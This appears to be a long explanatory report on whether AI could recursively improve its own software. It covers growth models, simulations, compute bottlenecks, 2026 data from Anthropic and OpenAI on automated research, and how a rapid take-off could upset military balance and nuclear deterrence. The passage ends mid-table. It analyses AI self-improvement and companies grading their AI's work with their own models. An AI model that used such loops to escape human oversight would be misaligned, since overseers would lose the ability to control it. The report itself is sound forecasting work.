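Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the last row, the difficulty rises slowly enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Progress that eventually fizzles can also be fast at first. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, but the software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

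The assumption that E rises in step with A is easiest to defend when better software only means software that needs less compute to run. Chan and colleagues extend it to improvements that make each system more capable, though they call this potentially questionable because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Ord points out that a model of efficiency alone describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

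### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues put numbers into the equation. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages from three fields of AI. These give p = 1.39 and r = 1.39, two figures that nearly coincide only because β is so close to 1. The rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. Each doubling of A multiplies the proportional growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long.
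2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A must double about 8.5 times, because log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how often better software halves the computing power needed to train a given AI system.
4. Nine doublings, rounding up, take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then the software would be about 500 times better in the model's units. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace. A company that suddenly had millions of automated researchers might speed up at once, before their improvements fed back into the research.

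Its λ of 1.40 is less cautious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes research more than twice as fast. Most versions of the model don't allow this, because they assume that parallel researchers lose some time to duplication and coordination. Forethought uses a λ of 0.6. With that value and r still at 1.39, β falls to about 0.43, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 37 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends heavily on λ.

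### Estimating r from past research

The values of λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) published for Epoch AI. They looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. For each field, they compared the rate of software improvement to the growth in the number of published papers, their stand-in for research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times the software doubles each time total research effort doubles.

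Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from this work. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both extend below 1, so a fizzle remains possible there. Older estimates for related kinds of software, collected by Forethought, spread just as widely, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

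The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models depend on "residual connections", a design feature that came largely from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed it. The measure of output is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for software and had to assume a constant pace.

They also estimated r without relying on papers, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic terms, its spending on computing grew at about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while the efficiency of language model training rose at 1.1. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input, total input grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold. This figure may be too low, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and chips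 have probably grown more slowly.

A more serious problem is that all these data come from years in which computing power grew rapidly. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to people may have come from the chips. Larger machines also made new kinds of improvement possible. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when a developer trains with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains with little. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays the same, so this source of easy gains disappears. Chan and colleagues accept that r would then be lower than the historical data suggest. They also note that most estimates ignore improvements to a model after its main training run, which biases the estimates of r downward.

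### A simulation with a ceiling

Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever, because there must be a limit to what software can do with a given set of chips. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated an explosion that slows down as it approaches such a limit. Their starting point is AI that can replace each researcher in a company with 30 equally able copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. They ran the simulation many times, drawing three main inputs from wide ranges:

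| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A fourth input, for the diminishing returns to parallel work, matters less. As the software improves, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. With the median inputs, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, and progress slows from then on. The runs produced these probabilities:

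| Amount of AI progress | In a year or less | In four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to about 60% and 20%. A "year of progress" means the progress that better software and more chips together have recently produced in a year. They assume each contributed half, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

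A run can therefore fit three years of progress into one without any acceleration, as long as it has an immediate speed-up of at least sixfold that lasts the whole year. The paper's range for the initial speed-up gives this a probability of about 60%, so the figure in the top left of the table depends heavily on how much a huge automated workforce would help on its first day. The most extreme result, ten years of progress in four months, does require acceleration, because even a constant 32-fold speed-up would produce only about five years of progress in that time.

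The obvious objection is that the inputs are largely guesses. Davidson and Houlden arrived at their median r of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate for computer vision five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
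| Researchers no longer get bigger machines to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| The easiest ideas have gone by the time AI takes over | 1.2 |

The adjustment from 3 to 1.7 is based on measurements. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI, which didn't hold performance fixed, found a doubling every nine months. The adjustment for capability draws on small experiments and studies of human productivity, and the others involve more guesswork. A moderate change to any of these adjustments could move the result to the other side of 1.

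The distance to the limit is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They then estimated how far software could surpass the brain by multiplying separate guesses for the gains from improvements such as better study material, a better learning algorithm and closer coordination between copies. The top of their range was a factor of 10^14, which they cut to 10^10 because it seemed extreme and they might have counted some gains twice.

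Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, applies the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to its results and lets readers enter their own numbers on a website. One variant begins before full automation and has AI's help build up over five years. This raises the chance of ten years of AI progress in one year from about 18% to 32%, mainly because the variant starts with a higher r and more room to improve. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, but this supports the conclusion only modestly because the variants share most of the same guesses.

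### Whether thinking can replace experiments

If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. The researchers might make up for this by thinking more carefully, to choose better experiments or catch mistakes before a run begins. If they can't, most of the new researchers will be waiting for results.

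Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of computing power, but when it is below 1, the scarcer of the two eventually limits what the other can add. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works out an example with σ at about 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Such a limit would rule out growth to infinity. But a 30-fold pace, for as long as it lasted, would still fit years of progress into months, so even with a bottleneck, a fast take-off might be possible.

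Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what the growth equation requires in each case:

| Elasticity σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r, multiplied by labour's share of research input, is above 1 |
| Below 1 | New ideas become easier to find as software improves |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

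The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. The more a company shifts its research from people to chips as chips get cheaper, the higher its elasticity must be. This method gave σ = 2.58, which would make an explosion possible if r is above 1.

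Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which assumed that the important input was the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that an experiment at the frontier became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as you would expect if they couldn't do without such experiments. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

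We can't determine from the data which version is right. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio taken from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version is also doubtful, because if it were correct, adding the size of the training runs to the analysis should have left the estimate of σ unchanged, but the estimate fell sharply.

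A common reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought points out that if researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could experiment on one. As algorithms improved, a fixed stock of chips would support more experiments of a given size. Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't remove the bottleneck if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, because the same algorithms allow a more powerful frontier model, and experiments at that level need as much compute as before.

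OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that researchers can sometimes learn a lot from small experiments. To sustain an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, the automated researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs, because a fixed reduction in the size of experiments isn't enough.

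In the case between the two, where σ is exactly 1, researchers disagree widely about how much a lack of new chips reduces r. Ho and Whitfill put computing's share of research input at about two-thirds. On that assumption, r is only a third as large when labour alone drives the explosion, and even the estimate of 1.9 for language models falls to about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden's simulation also sets σ at 1, but they reduced r by only a quarter for the lack of new chips, from 4 to 3. A reduction of two-thirds, with their other adjustments unchanged, would have left r at about 0.5. The two pairs of researchers start from similar data, but this one adjustment is enough to put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

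### Data, training runs and too many researchers

Better software doesn't automatically bring new data to learn from. Chan and colleagues say a lack of data should hinder AI research less than subjects such as biology, because automated researchers can quickly test whether a change helps. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current designs excel at tasks with no clear way to score an answer.

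We also don't know how much past progress came from better data. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments to find out, and say their confidence in an explosion might fall if data accounted for most of it. They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to measure how much a small budget limits their progress. This would test the bottleneck much more directly than company accounts can, though checking the results at the scale of the largest models would take the resources of a leading AI company.

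Long training runs are a separate obstacle to rapid progress. In the 17-month calculation, software doubles about every two weeks by the time the pace has risen tenfold, but large training runs can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for such a run, each new model would need to be about 100 times better than the last to keep up with that pace.

One way around this is to spend some of the efficiency gains on shorter runs. In an example from Forethought, training becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer uses a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. Davidson and Houlden built this into a variant of their simulation. On their rough estimate, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, or six times with retraining. Including retraining hardly changed the simulation's probabilities.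 Shortening runs is a good answer as long as they can keep getting shorter, but there may be a limit.

**Parallel research.** There must also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Jones's equation has no such limit, so even with λ below 1, an infinite workforce produces infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that no number of brilliant researchers could achieve this in five minutes, because experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists had tested the equation on economies where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and those tests provide little evidence about a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude.

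They describe an alternative from the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much research can achieve at any moment. Labour and software quality depend on each other, much as labour and computing do when σ is below 1. Adding researchers therefore helps less and less until the software improves. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's 2026 paper when they warn that the usual models may fail for very large workforces. His version is more realistic but harder to estimate, so it doesn't yet give a forecast to compare with the 17 months.

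### Growth in discrete generations

Jones's equation also treats the feedback loop as instantaneous. Ord's finding that a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth is a special case of an August 2026 theorem about loops in which each generation takes time.

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive generations. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

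- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the generations add up to infinity.

The first condition requires more than generation times that shrink towards zero. If the generations last 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date.

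Capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains in capability add up without limit. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on have an infinite total, so growth never reaches infinity in finite time, even if each generation multiplies capability by a huge and rising factor. If the times shrink just fast enough for their total to be finite, capability can reach infinity even though each generation adds less than the one before. Whether growth is singular depends almost entirely on how fast the loop speeds up.

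The first condition fails whenever there is a minimum generation time. But growth can still be faster than any exponential. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of current capability, the discrete counterpart of p = 2:

| Months | Capability | Gain over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 6 | 6 | 3-fold |
| 9 | 42 | 7-fold |
| 12 | 1,806 | 43-fold |
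| 15 | 3,263,442 | 1,807-fold |

An exponential that doubled every three months would have reached only 32 after 15 months. The curve in the table never becomes infinite, but that would make little practical difference to anyone trying to keep up with it. In the usual continuous models, growth faster than exponential almost always reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that when generations take time, growth can normally be faster than any exponential and still stay finite.

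He doesn't expect the gains per generation to rise as they do in the table. He thinks it quite plausible that each generation will improve capability by about the same proportion. In that case, progress would accelerate while automation shortened the loop from human speeds towards machine speeds. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than today, and would eventually level off as the software approached its limits.

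The speed of that exponential growth would depend on which loops matter. An AI can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but a better method for the main training run takes months to show results, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord thinks the quickest loops would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed, because each affects only a small part of the system. This is a plausible engineering judgement, but it doesn't follow from his theorem.

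The result also makes an explosion harder to recognise while it is happening. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, then under the usual models it would appear to be heading for infinity. Ord shows that the same figures also fit a curve that never reaches it. Measurements over a limited period cannot show which curve is right without strong assumptions about how the trend continues. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

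## What AI companies' own data show in 2026

The models of a software intelligence explosion depend on numbers that only AI companies have, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of them. Both report that AI does a large and fast-growing share of their research work. That alone doesn't show that recursive improvement is starting, because AI can do much of the work without making the whole process much faster.

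### How much of the work AI does

The figures below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June), Anthropic's index of research automation (September), and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Measure | Result | How the company got it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Software that traces lines to Claude |
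| Anthropic: success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026 | A Claude model as judge |
| Anthropic: gain in output from using AI | About fourfold in March 2026 | Poll of 130 research staff |
| Anthropic: AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Its own models' ratings of work records |
| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday | Under 1 before June 2026, 3.1 in mid-August | Agents' running time |
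| OpenAI: successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed human help | Over half in the past six months | An AI classifier |

The 80% figure probably understates how much of the code AI writes. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If a fifth of those lines were human work, engineers would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before they had coding agents. Anthropic says the fifth includes machine-generated code and lines that its tracing missed. But it also says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that human review of the code has become a bottleneck.

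The 26% is closer to a measure of research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated AI's automation of each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a brief request while a person supervises. At level 5, no person takes part. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that over 90% of Anthropic's AI research was at level 3 or above in August, and none was at level 5. With 26% at level 4, roughly two-thirds of the work was at level 3, where people still direct the AI closely.

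OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for a lot of help, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The figure of 3.1 agent workdays measures only how long the agents ran, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as a full day. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August than in any earlier month on record, but they had much more computing power than in 2025.

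### Who checked the figures

The companies did the rating themselves, often with their own AI. Fortune points out that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge that it had reached the intern goal. OpenAI's classifier also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make the reported success rates too high or too low. A biased judge can still measure a trend if its bias stays the same, but replacing the judge with a newer model may change the bias.

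In an outside review, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not cover the later data in the table.

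Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that they will monitor key metrics. The evaluators could also rate a sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings, which would be a simple check on the 26% figure.

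### Carrying out research and choosing it

AI performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much the original code could be improved, so real training runs would not speed up by the same factor.

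In a more open-ended trial, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

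Anthropic also tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed the models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, acting as judge and given the session's outcome, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who could tell these two kinds of moment apart would gain a lot from Claude's advice, but an AI working alone would need to choose well in both.

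### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

None of these measures shows whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, propose a test that doesn't require full automation. They ask when AI progress would speed up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is:

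return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is r from the earlier models. Those models assume full automation, in which case the other two factors multiply to 1 and only r matters. Before full automation, a 1% improvement in software may add much less than 1% to research effort, so the loop can be too weak even if r is well above 1.

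To measure capability, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index. As the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score and can estimate that score from any subset of them. They then put numbers on two of the three factors:

1. **Return to research: 1.** The efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips used to improve it. If the pace is steady, r is the ratio of the two growth rates.
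2. **Effect of software on capability: 6.5.** Across past models, 1% more training compute goes with about 0.065 more points on the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% better software has the same effect.

A 1% improvement in software adds 0.065 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1%, which is about 15% per point (1 ÷ 0.065). For example, Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

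Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of the actual gain per point. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. They combined Opus 4.8's 16-point lead over that model with the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll, which works out to about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At 15% per point, the total gain would have been more than ninefold.

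### How firm the two numbers are

The 15% threshold depends heavily on r. With the value of 1.9 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, which the same 9% would exceed. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing faster but progress is not, r would be lower and the threshold higher.

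The figure of 6.5 could be too high if the stock of chips is fixed, because some algorithms, such as the transformer, help much more in large training runs. Each point would then have to bring a larger gain in research.

The 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were probably increasing. If the first eight points had made staff only 1.3 times as productive and the next eight had raised that to four times, the average would still be 9%. But the gain over the last eight points would be about 15% per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

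But the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. The poll also asked about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points extend to Opus 4.8, and it measured the output of people, who are only one input to research.

A loop could also pass the test for a time and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI improves only part of the process. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power, eliminating the computing needed for one only halves the total. The 52-fold speed-up of small training code could have a similarly limited effect. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This second loop is slower, but with it overall progress could accelerate even if the software loop fell short.

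### Naam's larger gap

If the 9% and 15% figures are taken at face value, the loop needs to be about 1.7 times as strong. The futurist Ramez Naam, writing on the blog Noahpinion in September, estimated that it needs to be 5 to 10 times as strong. He expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies and eventually to automate its own research, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough.

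The two estimates are less contradictory than they look, because the gap changes a great deal with the answer to one question: how much has AI increased total research effort? Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far below Anthropic's fourfold. They also cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a one-third weight in research, a fourfold gain in what people produce raises total effort by only about 1.6 times (the cube root of 4). Keeping their other numbers the same gives:

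| Gain in people's output | Weight of labour in research | Gain in research effort per index point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | All of it | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 2-fold | All of it | 4.4% | 3.4 times |
| 4-fold | One-third | 2.9% | 5 times |
| 2-fold | One-third | 1.5% | 10 times |

The last two rows span Naam's range and are closer to what the test requires, which is the effect on all research effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the problem with labour's share, and used the fourfold figure to show that even a generous estimate falls below the threshold. Their 9% is therefore better read as an upper estimate for the whole period than as a best guess. The lower rows still assume an r of 1 and a constant gain per point, so they don't rule out a much smaller gap today.

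Naam's other evidence comes from OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. He estimates that their success rate was 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July than their average since January. Based on Epoch's benchmark index, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

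This comparison counts every intervention as a failure, although a researcher may step in to change the goal or save time. In OpenAI's data, success generally rose between January and July when the agents were allowed help. So AI may have become more useful to researchers without becoming much more independent of them.

### Whether progress has sped up

If the loop were already strong, AI should be improving faster than its growing inputs can explain. Epoch AI's figures for the best available model show fairly steady progress. The score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress sped up sharply around April 2024, before coding agents were in common use, so they can't have caused it.

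Ordinary growth in inputs accounts for a rise of about this size. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and software efficiency has grown about threefold a year. Using Cunningham and colleagues' value of 6.5, together they would add 16 to 18 points a year. The match is rough, since few figures for training compute have been published since 2024, but it leaves no obvious extra progress for automated research to explain.

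Doubling the pace of software progress would add about seven points a year to the index's rise, which should be visible if the faster pace lasted. Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. This is compatible with its staff poll, because if labour has a one-third weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in people's output would raise the total only 1.6-fold.

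Steady scores are weaker evidence about the last few months. OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its staff until June 2026, so most of the research behind Astra probably predates the company's heaviest use of agents. Any effect of the summer's automation would appear in later models.

### What would show that the threshold had been crossed

The most useful measurement would be the gain in total research effort per index point, with staff and chips held fixed. A company could measure this with a randomised trial in which some research teams use its newest model and others keep the previous one. The company would have to compare useful research results, since teams can produce more code or run more experiments without learning more. If the newer model scored two points higher, a gain of about 32% or more would put the company over the threshold of 15% per point. The company would also need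 to publish how fast its software efficiency and research inputs were growing, so that others could replace the assumed r of 1 with a measured value.

Spending could provide an easier indication. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI workers shows roughly how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that share by a second number, for how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies of the current one. The available estimates of this second number, from a 2023 study, are between 0.15 and 0.3 per index point. At 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI workers for the loop to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not be enough unless r were above 1.

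No company has published the share of its research compute used to run coding agents. OpenAI's 100-fold increase implies that its share was at most 1% six months earlier, but doesn't show how close to half it has come since. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems.

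## Rival states facing a take-off

Governments may have to respond to a take-off before anyone can tell from company data whether one has begun. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence could complete decades of military research in a few years. He concludes that the United States and its allies must develop superintelligence before China does.

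Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

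The claim about months needs more support than the claim about years. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, or a little over ten times the normal pace. At ten times, a two-year lead amounts to 20 years of technology, which is about what the coalition had. A three-month lead amounts to only two and a half years. For a lead of a few months to matter as much, military progress would have to run at about 100 times the normal pace, or the first superintelligent systems would have to win without much new hardware. Aschenbrenner suggests they might do so by hacking a rival's forces, threatening its leaders with small swarms of drones, or designing new biological weapons.

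Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A state that can destroy its attacker's cities is much harder to defeat, however old its tanks are.

### What it would take to defeat a nuclear state

Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, sets out what this would involve. The attacker would have to do all of the following at once:

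- stop the defender from launching its missiles as soon as it detects an attack;
- find all the defender's submarines and destroy them within minutes;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy its missile silos;
- shoot down any missiles that survive;
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has prevented this. For example, satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, but watching every ocean would take a huge number of satellites, and underwater drones to follow each submarine. Missile defence has also been too expensive. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

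The example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the price of an interceptor down to that of a missile. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious, because research and administration made up between about half and two-thirds of spending at two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale argues that parts could get much cheaper too, because a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 even if its components cost a few thousand.

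The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could make a disarming strike safe enough to try. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon argues that such a strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can test it in advance. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of working, all of them would work only 37% of the time. Backups would improve the odds, but the attacker could not reliably tell by how much.

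A strike that almost works may still be a disaster for the attacker. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* considers an attack that destroys 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal. If the arsenal had 1,000 warheads, 50 would survive, and missile defences that stopped 90% of those would still let five through.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon suggests it could build decoys, hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. It could keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks to protect them from hacking. A successful cyberattack would probably disable those systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

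The best reply to Fearon is that these countermeasures take time. As *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out, technology has always advanced slowly enough for nuclear states to protect their ability to retaliate, and a fast take-off might change that. But the leader would also need time to build and launch its satellites and interceptors, whereas the defender already has its submarines and warheads. A nuclear state would be in more danger a few years later, if the leader were still ahead.

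A larger economy wouldn't solve the attacker's problem either. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, yet Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on strength, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A state with far better AI could lose such a crisis if its rival cared more about the outcome.

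Fearon accepts that AI could help a state conquer a country that has no nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear rival doesn't consider vital. He also allows that a state's conventional forces might become much more powerful for a time if it could disable its rival's sensors and communications. So a lead in AI could give a state a lot of power without giving it a decisive strategic advantage, which would require dominating the nuclear states too.

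### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

Even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a government that disagrees with him might start a war. A state that expects to become much weaker has a reason to fight while it still can, and its rival may be unable to dissuade it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon described it in a 1995 paper on the causes of war, and Robert Powell later showed how large, rapid shifts in power can produce it.

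Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total. By fighting now, the declining state would get 0.5 but lose 0.2 in the war, which leaves 0.3. If the rising state has the same prospects, both would do better with a peaceful split of 0.5 each. But after its take-off, the rising state could take nearly everything. Even if it sincerely promised to leave its rival 0.5 for ever, nothing would force it to keep the promise. The declining state can therefore expect 0.3 if it fights now and close to nothing if it waits.

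The rising state could try to compensate its rival in advance. Suppose that whatever they are disputing yields a steady income, and that both states value each year's income 5% less than the previous year's. The most the rising state can offer is all of the income until the take-off:

| Time until take-off | Value of all the income until then | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.40 | 0.30 |
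| 7 years | 0.30 | 0.30 |
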